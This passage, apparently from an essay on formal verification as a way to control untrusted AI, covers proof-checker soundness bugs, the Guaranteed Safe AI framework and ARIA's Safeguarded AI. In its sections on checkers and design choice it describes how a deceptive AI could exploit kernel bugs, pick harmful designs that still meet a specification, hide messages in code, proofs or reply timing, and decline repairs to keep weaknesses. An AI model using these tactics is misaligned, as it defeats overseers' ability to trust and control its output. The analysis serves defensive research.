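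nanoda didn't have that second bug, so running both kernels should have caught it. But nanoda had an unrelated bug of its own, and Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both at once. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the original "disproof", of the Collatz conjecture about sequences of whole numbers, had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. It attributes the official kernel's fault to a mistake in the program and not to a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers have since fixed the bugs in both kernels.

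A fault outside the kernel can have much the same effect. The security company Trail of Bits found an error in one of Lean's low-level text-handling functions while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. The error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and a later version corrects it.

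There was also a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run. In the discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a commenter quotes the finder's description of the runtime as something the whole proof assumes to be correct. People who write and compile a component in Lean depend on that runtime both when they check the proof and whenever the component runs. This layer can be verified too. Kumar pointed out in the Isabelle thread that Milawa, a proof assistant that verifies itself, runs on a verified runtime called Jitawa.

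Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in the same thread that he had never seen work spoilt by soundness bugs in a prover, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models and incorrect axioms. This is good evidence that soundness bugs rarely mislead honest users, who would have to hit by accident a bug that supported their mistake, but an untrusted AI could search for one. The bugs of 2026 show that AI systems can already help find soundness bugs, which is useful both to people who repair checkers and to anyone who wants to fool them.

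Independent kernels are the main defence. Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all its checkers had unnoticed bugs. This is very reassuring for accidental errors. If two kernels each had a 1 per cent chance of accepting a given bad proof, and their errors were independent, both would accept it once in 10,000 times. This calculation doesn't apply to a producer that knows a bug in each kernel, as Kumar's demonstration shows, though each further kernel adds another bug that the producer would have to find.

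The kernels also have to be actually independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Even people who write kernels separately may misread the same difficult rule, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing proof checkers, makes such mistakes easier to find. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including variants of the same program, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers wrongly accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but the tests can only cover errors that somebody has thought of.

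Proving things about the checker itself is more thorough. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug, since fixed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs still need a checker, and they assume that the compiler and hardware work. They must also assume something beyond the logic they prove sound, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel. Even so, a bug like the one in July would have to get past such a proof before reaching a user.

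People can also keep the exported proof and recheck it whenever someone fixes a bug in a kernel. A component that had passed only because of the then-unknown bug would now fail, which is useful if people can still remove the component.

### A thousand designs

Even a sound proof that has been checked correctly can still leave choices to the solver. The comparator's documentation gives a small example in which people ask for a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solver supplies 38. The proof is valid, but 39 or a billion would also have satisfied the theorem. In another example, people ask whether a conjecture is true and leave the answer blank. The solver fills the blank with the conjecture itself, then proves that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Because of cases like these, the documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever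 a challenge leaves a definition open.

A specification for a component nearly always leaves some design choices open. If exactly 1,000 designs satisfy a specification, and 10 of them are harmful in a way it doesn't mention, a random choice among them would be harmful 1 per cent of the time. An AI that prefers harmful designs could choose one every time and still provide a valid proof that it meets the specification.

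Improving the specification may help less than it seems. If people discover nine of the harmful designs and rule them out, one of the remaining 991 designs is still harmful. The chance of picking a harmful design at random falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but a dishonest producer that can find the last harmful design will still deliver it every time. People who rely on a proof from an untrusted AI therefore have to ask how bad the worst design that meets the specification is, and how hard it would be to find. If the producer is honest, the typical design is a better guide to the risk.

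People could reduce the risk by asking for many designs and choosing one at random, but they would have to recognise when two designs were really the same. If the producer had to supply 100 different designs out of the 1,000, at most 10 could be harmful, and the risk would fall to at most 10 per cent. But real programs have endless trivial variants, so the producer could supply one harmful design 100 times with the variables renamed and a few lines reordered.

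The choice of design can also carry a message. Picking one of 1,000 designs conveys about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The AI might use this to pass information to another AI that will read the code, or to a later copy of itself. Hiding a message in something innocent is called *steganography*. Ten bits is about two letters of the alphabet, but a hundred such components would carry nearly 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary computer text. Real programs can carry far more. For example, ten instructions that work in any order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, which conveys almost 22 bits without changing what the program does.

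The proof is a much larger channel than the component, because a proof of several million lines contains a vast number of arbitrary choices that don't affect whether the kernel accepts it. People can close this channel quite easily by letting only the checking programs read the proof. But an AI that will repair the proof later would need to read it, so the people in charge would have to choose between closing the channel and making maintenance easier.

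### Proving that there is only one answer

Proponents of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework have proposed a remedy for steganography. The AI must prove that its solution is correct and also that it is the only correct one. If S(y) means that y meets the specification, and d is the design the AI delivers, the two theorems are:

`S(d)`

`for every y:  if S(y), then y = d`

The AI can then deliver d or decline to answer, but it can't choose among designs, so its decision conveys at most one bit. A similar idea appears in earlier work on *oracle AI*, a system that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list several proposals for controlling such a system. One is to allow it to answer only yes or no. Another is to reset it after each question, so that it can't plan a series of answers to manipulate the user.

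Even one bit gives the AI some influence. An AI that wanted to preserve a weakness in a program could decline whenever people asked for a repair, and they might conclude that the problem was too hard. Over 100 requests, the pattern of answers and refusals could carry up to 100 bits. The AI could also convey information through how long it takes to reply, unless people release every answer at a fixed time.

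Uniqueness also doesn't make the answer safe. If the specification permits harm, the one design that meets it may be harmful, though the AI no longer chooses it. Suppose people reduce the 1,000 designs to one by a rule unrelated to harm, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. The chance of a harmful design then returns to about 1 per cent, whatever the AI prefers. People have to fix the rule themselves, because an AI that proposed it could choose a rule that selects the design it wants.

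### Which tasks have a unique answer

Some tasks have a unique answer because each object has a *canonical form*, a standard way of writing it. A fraction has only one form in lowest terms with a positive denominator, so an AI that simplifies 6/8 must return 3/4. A whole number above 1 has only one list of prime factors in increasing order, such as 2, 2, 3, 5 for 60. An AI that produces such an answer can't hide anything in it, because it has no choice about what to write.

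A list of numbers also has only one sorted version, but countless programs can produce it. The earlier specification of sorting therefore leaves the AI no choice if people ask it to sort a particular list, but a lot of choice if they ask it to write a component that sorts any list. To leave no choice over a component, the specification must determine its text or circuit diagram, not just what it computes.

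Some components have canonical forms. A *reduced ordered binary decision diagram* represents a logical function as a series of tests on its inputs. Once people fix the order of the tests, two circuits that compute the same function have the same diagram, so an AI that had to deliver this diagram would have no choice about the design. But for some ordinary functions the diagram is enormous. For multiplication, it grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the tests, so the unique design for a large multiplier would be too large to use.

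The other way to get a unique answer is to ask for an optimum and add a fixed rule for ties. People might request the shortest program that sorts three numbers and, among programs of equal length, the first in alphabetical order. The AI would have to prove that no shorter program works, and that no program of the same length works and comes earlier in alphabetical order. Even for three numbers, ruling out programs shorter than AlphaDev's took a search through about 10³² candidates. A clever proof may avoid most of the search, but no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. The optimum may also be a poor design, because the shortest program leaves out every safeguard that the specification doesn't require.

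Most engineering specifications set limits and leave the values inside them open. The water plant's controller must act at a reading of 90 per cent, but one that acts at 85 also complies, as does one that keeps the valve closed all day. Engineers leave this freedom so that the designer can find a good compromise between cost, speed, wear and power. No compromise is best until someone decides exactly how much each of these is worth, and a mistake in those weights would be another gap in the specification. If people fixed every detail, they would have designed the component themselves and would have no use for an AI that finds designs they hadn't thought of.

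### Leaving the AI a few bits

For tasks without a unique answer, the same proponents suggest the weaker requirement of capping the *entropy* of the AI's choice, which is the average amount of information, in bits, that the choice can convey. If at most N designs are possible, the entropy is at most log₂ N.

Proving that only N designs meet a specification can be as hard as proving that only one does. It's easier to restrict the choice in advance. People could write the valve controller themselves and let the AI choose only the reading at which the valve closes, from the whole numbers 75 to 90. That choice carries at most 4 bits of information, and an engineer can examine all 16 possible designs. People can also pass a finished component through a trusted program that renames its variables and puts its parts in a standard order. This removes messages hidden in the names or order, but not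 those hidden in the choice of algorithm.

A limit on entropy controls messages better than it controls harm. If a specification permits two designs and one is harmful, the AI needs only one bit of choice to select it. The limit gives real protection against harm only when something other than the AI decides which designs it may choose from. In the example with 1,000 designs, suppose people drew two at random and let the AI pick one. The chance that either is harmful is about 2 per cent, so the AI could pick a harmful design at most that often. With four designs the chance is about 4 per cent, and with eight about 8. Each extra bit of choice at most doubles the risk. But people would need a trusted source of conforming designs to draw from, and if they had one, they might not need the AI.

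For most components, then, people will have to leave the AI some choice. As with the ranking function for Google's data centres, they will have to ask whether they could accept every design that meets the specification, including the one an enemy would pick.

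## Checking the assumptions about the physical world

Once installed on a real machine, the component may not behave as its description says. In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, the assumptions about the world, W, could be false, as could the further assumption that the hardware carries out S as written. Two philosophers argued in the 1980s that no proof could remove this risk.

### The argument that proofs can't reach the machine

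*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising Moon, which its designers hadn't allowed for. The officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

Smith's explanation of such failures goes roughly like this:

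1. A computer acts on the world through a model of it, such as "a strong echo from beyond the horizon is a missile".
2. Every model leaves things out, and a model that left nothing out would be too complicated to use.
3. A proof of correctness connects a program with a specification, and the specification describes the same simplified world.
4. The program's actions have effects in the real world, including the parts that the model omits.
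5. No mathematical theory covers the relation between a model and the world.

In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, are consistent. In 1960, a US early-warning radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the rising Moon for a missile attack. A program proved to report every strong echo from beyond the horizon would still have raised that false alarm.

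James Fetzer (1988) also argued, in *Program Verification*, that a proof can establish what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is an abstract object, but not what a machine will do when it runs the program. A running program is a chain of physical causes, and people can learn what those causes do only by observation, which never gives certainty. For the function that returns the larger of two numbers, the proof relied on the rule that after `c := a` the variable c holds the value of a, but a faulty memory cell can break that rule. Someone could extend the proof down to the logic gates, but it would then rely on an assumption about transistors.

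Ten verification researchers replied in an angry letter to the journal, arguing mainly that Fetzer had refuted a claim nobody in the field made. They knew they were reasoning about mathematical models of programs. John Dobson and Brian Randell (1989), in an article also called *Program Verification*, contrasted this private understanding with the subject's public image.

At least one claim of formal verification led to a lawsuit. Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised it as formally verified. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof, warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that nobody can prove anything about a physical device or an intention, only about descriptions of them. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the chip, sued the ministry in 1991 over the ministry's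 claims, but went into liquidation before a court could decide the case.

Smith and Fetzer were right about the logic, and their critics largely agreed. But the same logic applies to every bridge, and people cross bridges because engineers have tested steel and know how much load it bears. We can't tell from the argument how likely a model is to fail. A proof is also still useful, because it reduces an open-ended worry about a machine to a list of testable assumptions. Many components depend on the same assumptions about a processor, so evidence about those assumptions can build up over years.

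### Physics that the model left out

A missing assumption is harder to deal with than a false one, because nobody thinks to test it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes a famous example. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using a 10-by-10 block of cells on a reprogrammable chip. A program generated random designs, loaded each onto the real chip, measured how well it worked, and then bred and mutated the best.

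After a few thousand rounds, Thompson's evolutionary search had produced a circuit that distinguished two audio tones almost perfectly. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted tens of thousands of times faster than the tones oscillated. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip. The design apparently relied on physical effects, such as electrical interference between neighbouring cells, that the chip's standard digital description leaves out.

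Suppose an engineer had simplified this circuit by removing the unconnected cells, then run an equivalence check. The check would have passed, because those cells can't affect the output in the digital model. The new circuit would have been worse than the old one even though the proof was valid.

Engineers normally avoid this by restricting the designs they use. They give a circuit a clock and wait for its signals to settle before reading them, which makes the digital model a good description of the chip. Someone who commissions a circuit from an AI should therefore put these design rules in the specification, or have a trusted program enforce them. The rules don't remove every unwanted physical effect. Two of Thompson's colleagues, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated, and one design picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, with the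 tracks on its circuit board acting as an aerial. An AI that understood physics well could deliberately build such a receiver into a circuit that met its digital specification.

Hardware that follows all the usual rules can also surprise its owners. Kocher, Horn, Fogh and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how to read data that a program should have kept private. The vulnerable code looks perfectly safe:

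`if x < length then y := table[array[x] · 4096]`

The check is meant to stop anyone from reading beyond the end of the array. But fetching `length` from memory is slow, so a modern processor predicts that the check will succeed and continues before it finishes. If the attacker has supplied an x that is too large, the processor briefly reads a secret byte from outside the array. If that byte is 83, the processor then fetches the entry at 83 · 4096 in the table. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards y, but a copy of the entry stays in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. The entry for 83 comes back faster than the others, so the attacker learns that the secret byte is 83.

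Official descriptions of a processor's instructions cover the values in its registers and memory but leave out the cache. Under such a description, the program never reads outside the array, and a proof that it doesn't is valid. Google demonstrated the attack with small programs that Linux loads into its kernel after a built-in checker confirms that they stay within their own memory. These programs are modern relatives of the packet filters for which Necula and Lee wrote proofs.

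Researchers have since added this kind of guessing to their models. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) describe in *Spectector* a tool that can prove a program free of such leaks, and they used it to find mistakes in the protections that major compilers insert. But researchers could extend the models only because someone had already found the attack, and by 2018 companies had been selling processors of this type for over twenty years.

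### World model, specification and verifier

The safety argument in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework depends mainly on a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework in three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect their surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces or checks evidence that the outputs are acceptable according to the model. A *gatekeeper*, a simple mechanism between the AI and the world, lets an output take effect only if that evidence passes.

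The framework covers a family of methods with very different degrees of rigour.

| Part | Least rigorous | In between | Most rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none | a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, or a model of causes and effects that experts have audited | a model proved to follow from the laws of physics, or a proof that holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | none | people's judgements, or written rules in ordinary language, or a formal statement for one use | a formal account of everything people want |
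| Verifier | none | hand-made tests, automated searches for failures, or statistical estimates | a proof of a limit on the probability of harm |

The right-hand column is mostly an ideal. A realistic project would combine an audited model, a specification for one use and a proof. A claim of "guaranteed safety" needs checking to see which degree it refers to, because every error in a learned simulator carries over to a proof about it.

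The guarantee is usually a probability, because accidents in the physical world are rarely impossible. Suppose the water plant has a storm tank whose level goes up or down by one step each hour, and it overflows at step 10. Engineers have established that the chance of a rise in any hour is at most 1/3, whatever happened before. The level is now at step 2. To limit the chance that the tank overflows before it is next empty, an AI proposes a risk score for each level x:

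`B(x) = 2^(x − 10)`

The score doubles with each step up and halves with each step down, and it equals 1 when the tank overflows. If the chance of a rise is p, the average score an hour later is

`p · 2B(x) + (1 − p) · B(x)/2 = (0.5 + 1.5p) · B(x)`

This is at most B(x) as long as p is at most 1/3, so the score never increases on average. It starts at 2^−8, or 1/256. The chance of overflow is therefore at most 1/256, or just under 0.4 per cent, because a higher chance would raise the average score above its starting value.

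Mathematicians call a score like this a *supermartingale*. The checker only has to confirm that its average never rises in a single step. The proof doesn't need the exact value of p, so it covers both calm and stormy weeks. If p is exactly 1/3, the true chance of overflow is about 0.29 per cent, and the proved upper limit is a little higher.

If the climate changes and p rises to 0.4, the true chance becomes 2.2 per cent, more than five times the proved limit. The algebra is still right, but the engineers' assumption is false. If they thought there was even a 5 per cent chance of such a change, they would do better to collect more rainfall data than to ask the AI for a tighter proof.

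A limit can also be relative to what would have happened anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann mentions specifications that compare the probability of harm with what it would be if the AI did nothing. This is sensible for a tank that might overflow in a severe storm whatever the controller does. But someone has to define "nothing", and doing nothing might be the most dangerous choice for a plant that can't run without a controller.

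### Accurate without being exact

Because no one can predict the temperature of a tank or the path of a drone exactly, verification usually relies on a *sound overapproximation*, a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show and possibly some that it can't. If a component is safe for every behaviour in the model, it is also safe in the real system.

Suppose a heated tank must never reach 50 °C. The engineers don't know its exact behaviour, but their measurements support three limits:

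1. The sensor is never more than 1 degree out.
2. The temperature never rises by more than 0.5 degrees in a minute.
3. Once the heater is off, the temperature rises by at most 3 more degrees.

The controller takes a reading every minute and keeps the heater off whenever the reading is 44 or more. If the heater is on, the last reading was below 44, so the true temperature was below 45. By the next reading it is below 45.5. If the heater then goes off, the temperature stays below 48.5, so the tank never reaches 50. The proof doesn't establish whether the tank is at 20 degrees or at 48, and it doesn't need the room's temperature, because the three limits already allow for that.

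A model built from typical values would be more exact but less safe. Suppose the sensor is usually right, the temperature usually rises by 0.3 degrees a minute, and the tank usually warms by 1 more degree after the heater goes off. Under that model, the controller could wait for a reading of 48.5 before turning the heater off, and the temperature would peak at 49.8. On a day when all three quantities were at their limits, the temperature could reach 53.

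The cautious model rejects any controller that waits for a reading above 45.5 before turning the heater off. If the product comes out best at 47, a controller that held the tank there could not be proved safe, even though it would be safe on most days. The less the engineers know about the tank, the more controllers the model has to reject. If they could say only that the tank might warm by up to 25 degrees after the heater goes off, the controller would have to cut out at 23.5. In a room at 25 degrees it would never turn the heater on, so the component would be useless even though the model was sound.

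Overapproximation therefore works best for systems that engineers already understand well. The model can still leave out small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat many human players. But that simulation was only good enough on average. For the simulation to be sound, someone would have to prove or measure how far the real rubber can depart from the springs.

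Uncertainty also grows with time. The tank's controller works because it gets a new reading every minute. If it had to plan an hour ahead without a new reading, the second limit would allow a rise of 30 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI's plan for a limited period, then shutting the system down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again before the period ends. This makes the proof easier but doesn't protect against harm that takes longer to appear, such as slow corrosion.

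### Noticing that the model has failed

People can check a world model while the component is in use. A *runtime monitor* compares each new measurement with what the model allows, and if it finds a contradiction, it raises an alarm or hands control to a simpler backup.

For the heated tank, the model allows readings of up to 49.5, since the true temperature stays below 48.5 and the sensor may read 1 degree high. A reading of 49.6 would prove that at least one limit was wrong. But the sensor might also be reading 1 degree low, in which case the tank would be at 50.6. The engineers could instead set the alarm to go off at a reading of 48, when the tank can be no hotter than 49. The alarm would then sometimes go off when every limit still held, and operators who see too many false alarms learn to ignore them.

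A monitor takes longer to detect a wrong probability. If the storm tank's level rose in 50 of the last 100 hours, the assumption that p is at most 1/3 would be almost impossible to defend, because if it were true, the chance of that many rises would be less than one in a thousand. But eight rises in a row from step 2 are enough to make the tank overflow, and that could happen long before the evidence was convincing.

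A cautious model is also harder to contradict. If the sensor in the heated tank sticks at 30, the controller leaves the heater on and the tank boils, but the monitor receives a steady reading that satisfies all three limits. The limits cap how fast the temperature can rise but don't require it to rise. Adding a lower limit, such as "with the heater on, the temperature rises by at least 1 degree every ten minutes until the tank reaches 40", would let the monitor detect the fault, but the engineers would then have to establish one more assumption. They could also install a second sensor of a different type, so that one fault is less likely to mislead both the controller and the monitor.

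These checks cannot detect effects that nobody measures. To detect a processor leaking data through its cache, a monitor would have had to track the cache, and anyone who thought to include that would already have been close to discovering the Spectre vulnerability.

### Could a DNA machine carry a proof?

The longest public argument about this concerns machines that make DNA to order. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro challenged researchers to build one that wouldn't run without a proof of safety. In places they asked only for machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues later described a broader aim, a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit for any sequence the machine makes.

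In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that the broad version was hopeless. He said the only precise way to predict whether a new virus will harm people is to simulate the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group had simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with about 2 billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need detailed data about a particular body, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain had taken Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Someone might also cause harm without a virus, by using a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells.

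Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who is sceptical of the whole programme, made a similar objection in a talk. He thought reality was too complicated, and too much of it unknown, for such proofs.

Omohundro replied in early 2025 that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would have to refuse everything else. Proving this is a bounded task of the sort that AI can already do. The specification is roughly

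`if the machine makes sequence s, then s is on the approved list`

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, defended a more ambitious version at about the same time. She accepted that nobody could calculate how ill a virus would make a particular person, and proposed proving instead that the virus can't get into human cells. This would mean modelling every pairing of a protein encoded by the virus's genes with a protein on the outside of a human cell, to check whether the first could help the virus enter through the second. Each calculation would cover only a patch of the cell's surface with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair allowed entry, the virus couldn't infect anyone. She acknowledged that this test is stricter than necessary and would reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. Her longer-term plan was to store an antibody for each dangerous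 protein and refuse to make any protein for which no antibody could be found. She described all this as beyond present abilities.

Her proposal answers Dickson's main point, because ruling out an infection doesn't require simulating a body. The number of pairs to check is also manageable, at about 90,000, since the coronavirus behind Covid-19 has about 30 proteins and human cells have roughly 3,000 kinds on their surfaces. But the model as she described it doesn't seem to be sound. Influenza viruses enter cells by attaching to a sugar on the surface, which a check of only protein pairs could miss. People's surface proteins also vary, and several viral proteins may act together. Even a perfect proof about cell entry wouldn't cover bacteria given a gene for a poison, or a disease of wheat.

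The approved list is feasible now, at least for the software, but the board would still have to judge the biology. Laboratories mostly order DNA in short pieces and join them, so the members would have to consider what people could build by combining approved pieces. There are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 letters, so almost any new research would need one that wasn't on the list. A board that approved requests quickly might not examine them well. Making the machine more useful to researchers would mean approving more sequences, so its safety would depend more on human judgement.

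Another of Dickson's objections applies to every version. Even if a proof is correct, people still need to know that it describes the machine in front of them. Someone could have changed the circuit board, disconnected the gatekeeper or relabelled the bottles of chemicals. He concluded that such proofs would need continual physical inspections, and Omohundro agrees that resistance to tampering needs its own engineering. One of the open problems Ammann lists for her programme is how people who didn't produce a proof can know that it belongs to the system they are using.

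Dickson also expected AI to give little help with modelling until it became superhuman, which would be too late. That forecast now looks too pessimistic for machines that have a manual, since the agents in the Signal project wrote a formal model of a processor's instructions in 2026. He may still be right about systems that have no manual, such as the human body.

He was also right to warn against confusing verified software with a safe mission. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to 40, a worthwhile improvement that would still have left most of the risk in place.

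### Britain's attempt to build it

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, published the programme's original plan in early 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

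The programme had three parts. One group of teams would create the languages and software for world models and proofs. An organisation with an £18 million award would develop the machine learning. In its call for that award, ARIA envisaged a secure facility where the most capable AI would stay contained and produce narrower applications, each with a guarantee for its intended use. Other teams would then try the results on real problems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had joined this third part by April 2025.

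Most of that plan has changed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says he cancelled the machine-learning award shortly before applications closed because commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and he would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

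The programme next dropped a planned second round of physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to AI's rapid progress, which it says had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. This undermines the original strategy, because a gatekeeper around one facility protects people from the AI inside it but does little about similar AI that anyone can use without a gatekeeper.

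Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser, and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. She points to HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood prolonged attacks by expert hackers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries people. That is good evidence that proofs about software can hold up in the physical world. But the attackers were trying to take over the helicopter's computers, so the exercise didn't test any guarantee about how the helicopter flies.

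ARIA has described more theoretical work than finished demonstrations. In August 2026 it listed 22 projects on the mathematics of world models, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. The application team that ARIA features works on the supply of medicines. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chain and begun testing ideas with companies. This is sensible groundwork, but it doesn't yet include a physical system operating under a proved limit on harm.

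Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, are trying to produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and ways of containing AI agents. A further call remained open to teams that want to build verified components, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

Dalrymple's favoured example in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. At the water plant, this could stop an intruder from sending commands to the valves. It wouldn't show that the tank never overflows, because that still depends on the rain, the sensor and the valve. The programme has thus moved towards problems in which W is mostly about computers, which engineers understand much better than physical systems. The published reasons for the move are speed and urgency, so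 the move isn't evidence that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. But it means the programme may end, as planned, in late 2027 without having tested such guarantees on a large scale.

According to ARIA, teams in the open call work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of hackers attacks each verified system. This tests the new projects' assumptions in a way that the original plan didn't emphasise, because the hackers can look for attacks outside the model, like Spectre, as well as for ordinary mistakes. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her 2026 letter in SoTA Letters inviting applications, Ammann concedes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

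## When the component is itself an AI system

Each proof so far has followed the structure of a program or circuit, in which every branch or gate has a definite job. A trained neural network has much less structure for a proof to follow. It is a long calculation, and training adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers it multiplies and adds, until the outputs fit a set of examples. An untrusted AI might deliver a network as its component, for instance to spot obstacles in camera images, or even a new AI to replace itself.

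### Pushing a range through a network

After training, a network is a fixed function. It consists of *neurons*, each of which adds up its inputs with certain weights. In the most common design, a neuron then replaces a negative total with zero. Here is a network with one input, two such neurons and one output:

`h₁ = max(0, x + 1)`
`h₂ = max(0, x − 1)`
`y = h₁ − h₂`

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and the specification says that y must never exceed 2.5. A tester would try some values of x. A verifier works out what happens to the whole range at once:

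1. x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, so h₁ does too.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

This is a sound overapproximation, like the model of the heated tank, but it is too loose to prove the specification. The calculation combined the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together, because h₁ is 3 only when x is 2, and h₂ is then 1. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point h₂ is 0 and y is x + 1, which is at most 2. Above it both neurons are on, and y is (x + 1) − (x − 1), which is always 2. So y never exceeds 2, and the specification holds.

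In a larger network, splitting can take far too long. Three hundred neurons that can each be on or off have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers compute rough bounds first and split only where those are too loose, which often works. But Katz et al. (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases.

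### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 small networks to replace a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking a property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished.

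The same checks are now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property holds in 139 cases, and the tools found an input that violates it in the other 47. Of these violations, 39 concern a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

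The property about an aircraft straight ahead fails on three networks, which Katz and colleagues left out when they checked it. Those networks appear to cover situations where the two aircraft will stay at different heights for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be good advice. In that case the tools' result is correct, but the property was the wrong one for these networks.

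The table gives some results for the tool that won the competition. A case counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a violation.

| Network | Parameters | What the property says | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice follows ten rules | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to a given image don't change its label | 18 of 18 |
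| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the same | 123 of 200 |
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | rewording a message doesn't change its label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | the system stays safe from every permitted state | 12 of 12 |

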